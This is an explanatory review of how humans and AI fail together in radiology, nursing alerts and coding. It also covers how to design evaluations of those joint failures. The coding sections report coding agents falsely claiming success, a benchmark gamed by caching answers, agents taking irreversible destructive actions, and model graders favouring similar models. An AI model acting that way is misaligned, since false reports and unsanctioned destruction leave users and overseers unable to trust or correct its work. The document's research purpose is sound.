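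When a cancer doesn't show up on a mammogram, AI can still help decide who should have a different kind of image. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes ScreenTrustMRI, a trial of women whose mammograms were negative but whom an AI had rated as high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among women who had an additional MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. The AI only has to recognise which women are likely to have a tumour that the mammogram doesn't reveal, without finding the tumour itself.

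### How readers treat a wrong first opinion

In the French experiment, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*) had four radiologists act as second readers of mammograms from 220 women. The radiologists saw marks made either by a commercial AI or by one of five other radiologists. For a random half of the cases, they knew whether the marks came from the AI or a radiologist.

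The second reader missed the cancer in 13 of 316 readings (4%) when the first reader had found it, but in 32 of 52 (62%) when the first reader had missed it. These figures combine AI and human first readers. The gap of 57 percentage points is larger than the one for difficult cancers in the 2003 reliability model's worked example. However, the experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from relying on the first opinion and how much from some cancers being hard for both readers, because the same people did not also do readings without a first opinion.

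The second readers did not defer to the AI more than to colleagues. When the first opinion was wrong, their odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI, mainly because they dismissed many of its false alarms. They also corrected more of the first readers' errors when they knew whether the first reader was an AI or a person (19.1%, compared with 13.6% when they did not know).

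That scepticism led the second readers to dismiss 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly. Judging by the totals, they dismissed none that a human had marked. Final decisions were less accurate with the AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a radiologist (85.0%), partly because the AI's threshold produced more false alarms.

### Chest X-rays: help when the AI is confident, harm when it isn't

Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz tested how radiologists combine an AI's probabilities with their own judgement, an experiment Moehring described in an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*. More than 225 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with the help of an AI trained on about 250,000 images. The AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, so most could have improved by copying it. On average, though, access to the AI made no difference to their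 accuracy.

The average again combined opposite effects. Seeing a confident AI assessment made radiologists more accurate, especially when the assessment was that a patient did not have a condition, but seeing an uncertain one made them less accurate than they were with no help.

Moehring attributes this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which limited the benefit of its confident answers. They also made the double-counting mistake that Amin and colleagues modelled, which Moehring says can do harm, particularly when the AI is uncertain. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-analyses the same data and also finds that radiologists gave the AI too little weight.

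The experiment partly supports the claim that AI helpers fail where people most need help. The advice did harm on cases where the AI was uncertain, but these were not necessarily the cases radiologists found hardest. One remedy would be to show the AI's probability only when the AI is confident. Radiologists would then have to learn that a missing probability means the AI is uncertain. In Alberdi's experiments, readers apparently took an absence of marks to mean that nothing was wrong.

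Doctors may also give an AI more weight after months of using it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged. By the second year, they rejected 12%.

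The drop in rejections could be a success, if radiologists had learned that the AI was usually right, or a sign that they had stopped checking. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled over the period, which would leave less time to question the AI. Patient mortality did not change, but many mistaken diagnoses don't kill anyone, so mortality is a blunt measure. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether the kind of rejections radiologists stopped making had been right. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots and others accepted almost all of them, so an average rate of agreement describes few of them well.

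### Nurses and misleading predictions

Hospitals also use AI to predict which patients are about to get worse. A patient's condition changes from hour to hour, so a warning is useful only if staff still have time to act.

The engineers Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested how 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses respond when such predictions are wrong. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the experiment. Each participant viewed ten patients' vital signs, laboratory results and background information, and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Depending on the experimental condition, they had no AI help, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, notes pointing out relevant data, or both the prediction and the notes.

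When the AI's predictions were more accurate, participants did 50% to 60% better. When the predictions were most wrong, participants' performance fell by more than 100%. These are relative changes in a score based on people's concern, so they can't be converted into a number of missed emergencies. They suggest that a badly wrong prediction can hurt performance more than an accurate one helps. The overall effect on a hospital would depend on how often the AI is badly wrong, which a laboratory experiment with chosen cases doesn't measure.

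The notes had little effect on people's concern, even when the notes pointed to data that did not support the prediction. Rayo said the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the notes had. So we can't rely on an explanation to protect people from a wrong answer shown beside it. A design without the red bar might work better, or it might lead people to ignore accurate predictions too.

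Neither the nurses nor the AI did better on every case, so each could in principle have corrected some of the other's mistakes. The experiment may underestimate how often nurses on a ward would correct the AI, because nearly all the participants were students and they had only the data on the screen. A nurse at the bedside can also see and talk to the patient.

In *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), nurses on four hospital units recorded how worried they were about each patient at the start of every shift, and again whenever their worry increased. Across 3,185 patients, this worry helped predict who would deteriorate within 24 hours. The team points out that models built on electronic records may miss information available to nurses. For example, a patient may seem confused or unusually quiet before anyone has written it down. If nurses spend more of the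 shift looking at the same records the model uses, their mistakes will be more similar to the model's.

### Warning staff before they already know

An accurate alert can still come too late to help. For example, when doctors suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they order blood cultures and start antibiotics, and both actions go into the patient's record. A model that uses the record may then raise its estimate of risk because of those actions, so its apparent ability to predict sepsis may come partly from what the doctors already suspected.

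An invented example shows how much this can distort an evaluation. Suppose 100 patients develop sepsis. Doctors recognise it promptly in 70 and order tests, and the alert goes off for 66 of these patients after the orders appear. In the other 30, nobody suspects sepsis, and the alert goes off for only six. The developer can truthfully report that the system flagged 72 of 100 cases, but it flagged only 20% of the cases where doctors needed a warning. Doctors and the alert both missed 24 cases. If their failures were unrelated, they would both miss about eight.

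Counting only alerts that arrive before staff suspect a problem can make a system look less useful than it is. A doctor may order a blood culture at noon, then be called to another emergency, and the patient may still not have had antibiotics by six o'clock. An alert at one o'clock would not improve the diagnosis, but it could bring treatment forward by hours. An evaluation therefore needs to record when staff first suspected each patient's problem, when the alert went off, and when treatment began. It also needs a comparison with similar patients whose doctors got no alert, because the doctor might have returned at half past one anyway.

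*Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems* cites a review that found 14 AI systems that hospitals were using to predict patient deterioration. Researchers had published analyses of past records for 12 of them, but only one had a published figure for its accuracy after the hospital began using it.

Past records can't show how staff will respond to a system's alerts, and the system's accuracy is also hard to interpret once it is in use. If an alert leads a nurse to call a doctor in time and the patient recovers, the record may show a predicted deterioration that never happened. Evaluators who don't account for the treatment will count this success as a false alarm.

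## Code assistants: unfamiliar code and debugging

A programmer can usually run the same code again and undo a change that breaks it, whereas a hospital can't treat the same patient both with and without an alert. Code assistants include chat tools that answer questions and agents that edit files, run tests and work for hours on their own. With either kind, the programmer who accepts the code is responsible for it.

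A programming task can be hard because it is long, the codebase is unfamiliar, it needs a rare language or library, no test reveals the fault, or it depends on a requirement nobody wrote down. People and AI may differ greatly in which of these they find hard. A new employee may need weeks to find their way around a large codebase that an agent can search in minutes. But the employee might learn over lunch that the finance team needs every date in a certain format, which the agent can't find if no file mentions it.

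### Long tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* grades software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to each AI model's success rate against that time. A model's "time horizon" is how long a task takes a person, not how long the AI works, at the point where the curve crosses 50%.

These figures go out of date quickly. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update found that leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The estimates have also become less certain, because few test tasks are long enough to challenge the best models. The 95% interval for Opus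 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

A task's length only partly explains how hard it is for an AI. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would not have helped a user whose task was one that GPT-5 always failed.

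Early mistakes can also spread over a long project. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine leading models 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests on one codebase. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua, then upgrades it through successive versions of the language. The agent has two to four hours for each request and starts from the code it left after the previous one. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed the task in 18.5% of its attempts, and 38 of the 69 tasks were not completed by any model.

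Those scores are low partly because a single failed step fails the whole chain. The average chain has about eight steps, and an agent with an 81% chance of passing each one would complete all eight only 18.5% of the time. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) similarly found that models made substantial progress on many long tasks without finishing them.

A nearly finished program can still save a lot of work if the programmer knows it is unfinished. Zeng and colleagues found that failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations. The programmer then has no sign that they need to take over, like the doctor with X-rays from an unfamiliar scanner.

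### New problems, rarer languages and unwritten requirements

Current models can solve many coding problems that are new to them. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 116 medium and hard contest problems published after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 91.4% of them, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 71.6%. However, contest problems are of a familiar type and state everything the program must do. A company's private codebase may be less familiar to the models because it has its own libraries and conventions.

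The repeat of the 1986 missile experiment offers a small test of rarer languages. Ron and colleagues asked for the same program in Python, Rust and Pascal, an older language now much less common than Python. Of 23 attempts in each language, 18 passed the acceptance tests in Python, 17 in Rust and 13 in Pascal. With so few attempts, the gap could be due to chance. Most of the failures were also easy to notice. Of the 21 failed attempts, 12 never produced the required program, five produced programs that crashed at once, and only four produced programs that ran but gave a wrong answer.

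Unwritten requirements can cause failures that are much harder to notice. The missile specification includes conditions about angles but doesn't say which of two mathematically equivalent formulas to use. Because the programs compare numbers with a small tolerance, the two formulas give different results when an angle is very close to the limit. Some programs failed for this reason, although their formula was a reasonable reading of the text.

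Benchmark designers try to avoid leaving requirements unstated, because an agent can't fairly lose marks for a rule it was never given. Zeng and colleagues cite a review of SWE-bench, an earlier coding benchmark, in which annotators flagged 38.3% of sampled tasks as underspecified. In their own benchmark, Zeng and colleagues tied every request to a published specification, release history or existing program. That makes the scores fairer, but readers can learn little from them about how agents handle requirements that a colleague knows but hasn't written down.

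METR's tasks are also self-contained and well specified. METR reports that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when their work was judged as a whole instead of by automatic tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Missing requirements are one plausible reason for these results, but messy work also differs from benchmark tasks in other ways.

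An AI agent can miss a requirement that isn't in the files, but the programmer who asked for the code may know it and could catch the mistake by comparing the result with what the team needs. A newcomer using the same agent probably wouldn't know the requirement either, and so would miss the mistake.

### Learning a new library with AI

Programmers have to understand generated code to catch mistakes in it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people learn less about a new library when an AI helps them use it. The participants were 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks using Trio. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which could write correct code for both tasks.

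Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group that had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group took about two minutes less on the tasks on average, but this difference was not statistically significant. Everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

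The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which means finding and explaining errors in code. This is the skill a programmer most needs when generated code fails. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI learned to debug by running into more errors and resolving them alone. They had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four participants who left all the coding to it averaged 39% on the quiz. Another four, who repeatedly asked it to check or fix their code, averaged 24% and took the longest. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. But these groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions.

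The experiment measures learning, not the loss of an established skill, because no participant had prior skill with Trio. Participants also took the quiz right after the tasks, so the results don't show whether a few weeks of work would close the gap. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that in other learning experiments, people repeatedly performed better with AI, but what they could later do alone either did not improve or declined. It adds that this evidence does not prove AI is eroding learning at scale.

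Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers on the practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to the entry lists of two in-person contests that ban AI. The patterns are consistent with these contests admitting people who use AI to support their practice and excluding those who use it instead of practising. The two groups' online results might look the same, because Codeforces does not stop anyone from using AI.

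### Experienced developers on their own code

METR's studies of experienced developers measure how AI affects the time they spend on familiar code. In the first, in early 2025, 16 developers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save time.

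The follow-up, which began in August 2025, used newer tools and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included a slowdown of up to 9%. The re-analysis *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* finds speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the context, though some of its assumptions were deliberately chosen to favour large effects.

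METR considers the follow-up unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take the developer 20 hours alone. The study therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, and METR thinks the true benefit was likely larger than its estimates.

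These results don't suggest that AI helped least on the code people found hardest. The 2025 slowdown occurred on projects the developers knew well, where they presumably needed little help, and at least some of the tasks missing from the follow-up were long ones that AI could do quickly. But a task that takes 20 hours may be tedious rather than difficult. The main results also measure time, not errors, and some developers said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI.

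METR has since tried giving everyone the same task, so that participants can't withhold tasks they would rather do with AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6. Newer models seem much more useful for this kind of work, but the pilot did not compare working with AI to working without it.

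### Can a second model catch the mistakes?

Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers often miss faults that their tests don't reveal, but teams can ask another AI model to review the code. Xiang and colleagues tried every pairing of Claude and Codex on their 116 contest problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, then submitted a final program without running any code.

| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
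|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review greatly improved Codex's programs, but Codex's review fixed three of Claude's programs and broke 13. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes a similar weakness, that models tend to find fault with correct code. Even the best pair of different models solved two fewer problems than Claude did alone, so the improvement in Codex's programs may have come from Claude's greater ability and not from having a second opinion.

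Claude's review also failed more often on the problems that Codex had got wrong. After the review, the final program was wrong for seven of those 33 problems (21%), but for only five of the 83 that Codex had got right (6%). As with the readers of mammograms, this gap could exist because the same problems were hard for both or because Claude relied on Codex's draft.

Reviewers that never see each other's findings also miss many of the same errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), Claude wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts and planted five errors in each. A new Claude session found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, but both missed 65. If their misses were unrelated, both would have missed about 54. Together they found 85, compared with 64 for two Claude sessions, but they did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews. The exact numbers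 deserve little weight because an unaudited program did the scoring and Song could not verify some of the records.

Larger comparisons also find that models share errors. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, collected programs by 12 models for 224 contest-style problems. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised the rate of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. With programs from a single model, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected gain. Using different models therefore helps, but much less than it would if they didn't share errors.

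Models often fail on the same cases and make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. This matters for review because a model that shares the writer's misconception is likely to approve the mistake.

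The more accurate the models were, the more similar their errors were, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend. It also found that models marking other models' answers gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. Neither study tested code review, and the models are now old. The trend may arise because better models make fewer random slips, so the errors that remain are mostly shared misconceptions, as Knight and Leveson suspected of well-tested programs.

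*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection, and suggests requiring several different reviewers to agree. It accepts that a model may miss the kinds of faults that similar models tend to introduce. Requiring agreement would catch some of these faults, but the overlap that Nogueira and colleagues measured makes unanimous approval weaker evidence than it appears.

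Long tasks are hard for models to review as well as to complete. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested whether models could find the first mistake in records of agents' work. The best model found it in 26.8% of software-engineering runs, and accuracy fell as the runs got longer.

### Time to recover, and faults that pass the tests

A programmer who doubts a piece of code can spend a day examining it, whereas a driver may have two seconds to respond to a failure. Tests can expose a fault before the code reaches users, and version control keeps earlier copies, so the team can restore one that worked. A programmer and an AI can therefore both miss a fault without anyone being harmed, if something reveals it in time.

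Code can pass its tests without doing its job. While trying to cheat their own benchmark, Zeng and colleagues found that a program could make an encryption function look 194 times faster by storing its answers and returning them when inputs repeated, compared with 38 times faster for a genuine solution. They fixed the test by changing the inputs on every timed run, but an ordinary project may have nobody looking for such tricks.

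Restoring the old code also can't undo everything an agent does. *Locating Hidden Failures* reports that some runs scored as successful included irreversible, destructive actions. If an agent deletes customer records that have no backup, restoring the old code won't bring them back. A silent fault can do more damage than a single misread X-ray, because it can affect everyone who uses the software until somebody notices.

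These studies don't directly test whether programmers who rely on AI for a long time become worse at catching its mistakes. Shen and Tamkin measured what people learned about a new library in about an hour, METR measured how fast experienced developers worked, and the experiments on AI review had no human reviewers. Long-term users might lose debugging skill because they write less code, or keep it because they spend so much time fixing what the AI wrote. Testing this would take the same kind of before-and-after comparison as for drivers, with experienced programmers checking faulty AI-written code.

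## Designing an evaluation of joint failure

No study described so far measured shared difficulty, reliance and skill loss in the same people on the same cases. A single evaluation could measure all three, but its designers would have to decide in advance what counts as a failure, who works with and without the AI, and which cases are hard.

### What counts as a failure

A doctor's final decision about a fracture is either right or wrong, but an AI helper can also fail by giving no output or by giving it too late to use. The designers therefore need to set a deadline for each kind of case, based on how long a person needs to act. Under such a deadline, the warning that one of the Fords requested in the last 0.2 seconds before its crash would count as missing.

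The evaluation should also set a deadline for people, because they can fail by responding late. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) lists delayed responses alongside errors of omission and commission. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) notes that after automation fails, operators can be slower or less accurate than when they do the same task without it. A fair test of a handover therefore compares people who take over from the automation with people who did the task manually throughout.

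A missing output can have several causes. A mammogram without marks could mean that the software found nothing, never ran, or was set by its developer to withhold doubtful results. If the woman has cancer, the AI has failed in each case, but the person reading the mammogram may respond differently, so evaluators should record the cause. They should also check that they aren't counting correct answers as failures. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored one model on the same civics questions in two ways. It got 20.8% when a program searched its free-form replies for an answer letter, and 93.9% when it was told to put the letter in a box.

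False alarms need a separate count because they can also do harm, such as sending a healthy woman for a biopsy or making a car brake hard on a motorway. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* treats them as a minor problem compared with missed hazards, which is plausible for a laboratory safety check. In cancer screening, evaluators can calculate joint failure separately for women with cancer, when the AI and the reader both miss it, and for healthy women, when the AI raises a false alarm and the reader acts on it.

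### Four comparisons on the same cases

Suppose a hospital measures doctors' average accuracy with and without a fracture helper, and it is 95% both times. The helper may have changed nothing, or it may have corrected 20 mistakes per 1,000 X-rays and caused 20 others. The hospital also can't tell whether the helper's own errors fell on hard X-rays, or whether doctors working alone would have misread the same ones. It would have the same problem if accuracy rose to 96% with the helper. Testing the three propositions takes four comparisons.

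| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The AI alone, on hard and routine cases, and on novel and familiar ones | Whether the AI errs more on hard or novel cases |
| People alone, on cases the AI gets wrong and cases it gets right | Whether the same cases are hard for both |
| People with and without the AI, separately for cases where its output is right and wrong | Whether wrong output causes errors, and how many errors right output prevents |
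| Long-term users and people who have not used the AI, all working unaided | Whether using the AI weakens skill |

With an unaided group, evaluators can separate shared difficulty from reliance, which was impossible with the figures in the mammogram model. Suppose unaided doctors misread 40% of the X-rays that the AI gets wrong, and doctors who see its answers misread 60%. If the evaluators assigned the doctors at random, the extra 20 percentage points are a reliance effect. The other 40 are errors that doctors make without the AI's influence.

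Evaluators can't skip the second comparison by multiplying the human and AI error rates. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* calls for benchmarks that measure how far human and AI errors overlap, but its projections assume the errors are independent. For a researcher who notices 80% of hazards and an AI that notices 70%, it multiplies the miss rates of 20% and 30% to estimate that both miss 6%. With those accuracies, the true figure could be anything from zero to 20%.

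The test cases should include some that people find easy. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) set two minimum requirements in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*: measuring people and AI together, and using challenging cases on which the AI's performance ranges from strong to poor. In their nurse study, misleading AI predictions made nurses misjudge patients whom nurses without AI had assessed with ease, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). A test limited to cases that nurses find hard would have missed that harm.

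To measure how the AI performs alone, a hospital can run the software on live cases without showing staff the output. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) calls this silent deployment. Once staff act on the output, the hospital also needs a comparison group, as with the alerts for deteriorating patients.

Small differences between the groups can also reverse a result. Shi and colleagues took the most common answer from each group of people. On one dataset, they at first had about seven unaided answers per question but only about three from people with help. Larger groups vote more accurately, so the help looked harmful partly because fewer people had voted. On another dataset, their software discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because of their format, but only 0.08% of the answers from people using Gemini's subtasks. That loss accounted for most of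 the apparent benefit of the subtasks. Shi and colleagues corrected both problems before publishing. An evaluation also needs a record of what each person saw, since an AI may give a different answer the next time.

### Labelling difficulty without circular reasoning

Defining hard cases as the ones the AI got wrong guarantees the conclusion that the AI fails on hard cases. Suppose an AI misreads 100 of 1,000 X-rays by chance, so that no X-ray is harder for it than any other. An evaluator labels those 100 "hard" and runs the AI a second time, and the AI again makes errors at random.

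| | 100 "hard" X-rays | 900 "easy" X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the run that supplied the labels | 100 | 0 |
| Expected errors in a new run | 10 | 90 |

The AI fails on every hard case and none of the easy ones in the run that supplied the labels. In the new run, its error rate is 10% in both groups.

The same mistake can make a useless helper look valuable. Suppose a doctor made the random errors, then reread all the X-rays with a helper that has no effect. Errors on the "hard" X-rays would fall from 100 to about ten, while errors on the "easy" ones would rise from zero to about 90. An evaluator could easily conclude that the helper prevents errors on hard cases and causes them on easy ones.

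Errors depend partly on difficulty and partly on luck, so labels based on them reflect both. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) warns that a test can overstate difficulty if the model used to select the questions also answers them. One remedy is to use one sample to label the cases and another for the test. Huang and colleagues tried this with six AI models. They tested each model on only the questions that at least one of six other models had got wrong. Although the tested model had played no part in the selection, it scored 8 to 16 percentage points lower on these questions than on the full set, which suggests that they were harder.

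Such labels soon go out of date. Huang and colleagues chose their final questions using seven models, which scored between 47% and 75% on them. Within six weeks newer models had scored above 75%, and the best now scores 91.6%. Labels based on what people find hard should last longer, and they suit the question better because the claim is about cases where people need help.

To get these labels, evaluators can ask several people outside the trial to judge each case unaided, and label the case with the share who get it wrong. The labellers should not confer. In a forecasting study that *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analyses, pairs of forecasters on the same team, who saw each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Having had the same training made no such difference. The forecasters may not have been assigned to teams at random, but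 keeping labellers apart is easy. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* also ranked people on half of the items and scored them on the other half. This precaution would have helped in the mammogram trial, where the researchers picked the six best readers after seeing the results.

Experts can also rate what a case demands without knowing how anyone did on it, since knowing the outcome may make a case seem easier than it was. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) notes that estimates of missed breast cancers range from 10% to 35% and depend on whether reviewers knew of the later diagnosis. In ADeLe, Zhou and colleagues rate length separately from mental demands, because ten simple additions marked as one exercise produce more failures than a single addition but need no more skill.

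### Labelling novelty separately

Evaluators need to label separately whether a case is novel to the AI and whether it is novel to the person. For the AI, they can record whether the training data included the same scanner, hospital and type of patient. If the developer won't tell them, they can at least use cases recorded after the training data's cutoff date. For the person, they can count the similar cases he or she handled in the past year.

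As with the unusual questions in ADeLe, the evaluation should then compare novel and familiar cases that are equally hard for unaided people. Including a clear X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner and a faint fracture from a familiar one would help separate novelty from difficulty.

### Where to find hard cases

Archives of crashes and missed diagnoses are a good source of situations for evaluators to recreate, though they can't supply failure rates because they leave out the successes. For example, a simulator could present the stopped car from San Antonio to many drivers, with and without automation and in different lighting.

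Some hard cases only become known later. When a reader and an AI both miss a cancer, nobody orders a biopsy. A hospital that checks only the women flagged by the reader or the AI will count every joint miss as a correct "no cancer" and measure a joint-miss rate of zero. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) avoided this by linking old mammograms to a cancer registry and counting any cancer diagnosed within two years. Evans and colleagues also used mammograms that readers had judged clear a year or two before a diagnosis, if a radiologist could see the tumour in hindsight.

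Evaluators can also build cases, as IIHS did with its dummy in reflective strips. This allows them to change one feature at a time, but the cases may be unrealistic. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) points out that choosing cases because a particular model fails them can remove every example of a skill the model has mastered, even though the task still requires it. If a later version lost that skill, the test would not detect it.

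Natural changes, such as a new scanner or the first month at a new hospital, provide realistic novel cases. But a new hospital also has different patients and staff, so evaluators need unaided readings from both the old and new hospitals.

A collection of hard cases also tends to include faulty ones. When Huang and colleagues reviewed subjects with low scores, they found questions that referred to a missing picture. After checking all 148 subjects, they withdrew 2,180 questions, most of them because a picture was missing.

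Evaluators should report results separately for each level of difficulty before combining them. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) shows that changing the mix of difficulty can change which of two models looks better, and that a test with no questions at some level can't detect improvement there. Evaluators can then weight the separate results by how often each level occurs in real use.

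### How rarity changes people's attention

Reweighting doesn't solve every problem with an unrealistic case mix, because people search differently when they expect to find something. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

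Evans and colleagues found a similar effect in a working clinic. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a test case. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways too, but the radiologists probably had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

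Al-Bazzaz and colleagues show how this can distort a test of AI. In their study, readers judged 758 mammograms, half with cancer, first without AI and then with it six weeks later.

| | Cancers found | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, without AI | 61% | 98% |
| Study readers without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study readers with AI | 75% | 86% |

With AI, readers in the study missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. But the readers had become much more suspicious than screening radiologists normally are. The test's developers had set the AI's threshold for ordinary screening, and seeing its answers brought readers' suspicion closer to normal. Readers in a real clinic would have less excess suspicion for the AI to reduce, so we can't tell from the study whether this AI would make them miss more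 cancers there.

Rarity can also make people's errors overlap. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51% of the cancerous ones, and majority votes among seven students missed even more. They also ran an experiment on a medical labelling platform, where cancerous cells always made up 20% of the images to be labelled. The platform mixed in other images and gave people feedback on their answers to those. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images were cancerous than when 20% were. The feedback people get while they work can therefore affect a trial's result.

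A trial can also make the AI fail unrealistically often. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more automation failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. A trial in which the AI is wrong half the time may therefore make people look better at catching its errors than they would be at work.

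Evans and colleagues slipped known cases into normal work, which avoids most of these problems. This method suits mammograms because radiologists often read them in batches after the patient has gone home. Researchers can't put a stopped car on a real motorway, so they have to test drivers in long simulator sessions in which almost nothing happens.

### Measuring skill over months

Short experiments can show what happens when people lose access to an AI, but not whether a skill fades. In *Borrowed or kept?* (2026), people took an unaided test 15 to 20 minutes after using AI. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen* (2026), which covers six weeks, students took a writing test before using the AI, wrote four rounds of reports with it, and then took a final test without it. Because the final test came immediately afterward, it does not measure how much students retained.

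Repeated unaided tests would show whether skill gradually declines. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance in an ex vivo robot-assisted renal wound suturing training model* (2026) describes surgical training with three such tests. Trainees who had practised with AI guidance did better without it than the other trainees. They were still learning, so the result is weak evidence about experienced surgeons. Still, an evaluation should be able to detect improvement as well as decline.

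The Polish colonoscopy study had no comparison group, so other changes that winter could explain its result. Introducing an AI helper at different hospitals at different times would provide one. For example, eight hospitals could receive the helper in random order, two every six months. In the first winter, researchers could use the six hospitals still waiting to measure how much detection changes without it. The weakness is that this comparison group shrinks every six months and disappears when the last two hospitals start.

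A withdrawal period can help separate a habit of relying on the helper from a loss of skill. Doctors could take an unaided test on the day the helper is switched off and another a few weeks later. A quick recovery would suggest habit, while a lasting drop would suggest lost skill. However, doctors also get practice from working without the helper, so a recovery could also mean that they regained lost skill.

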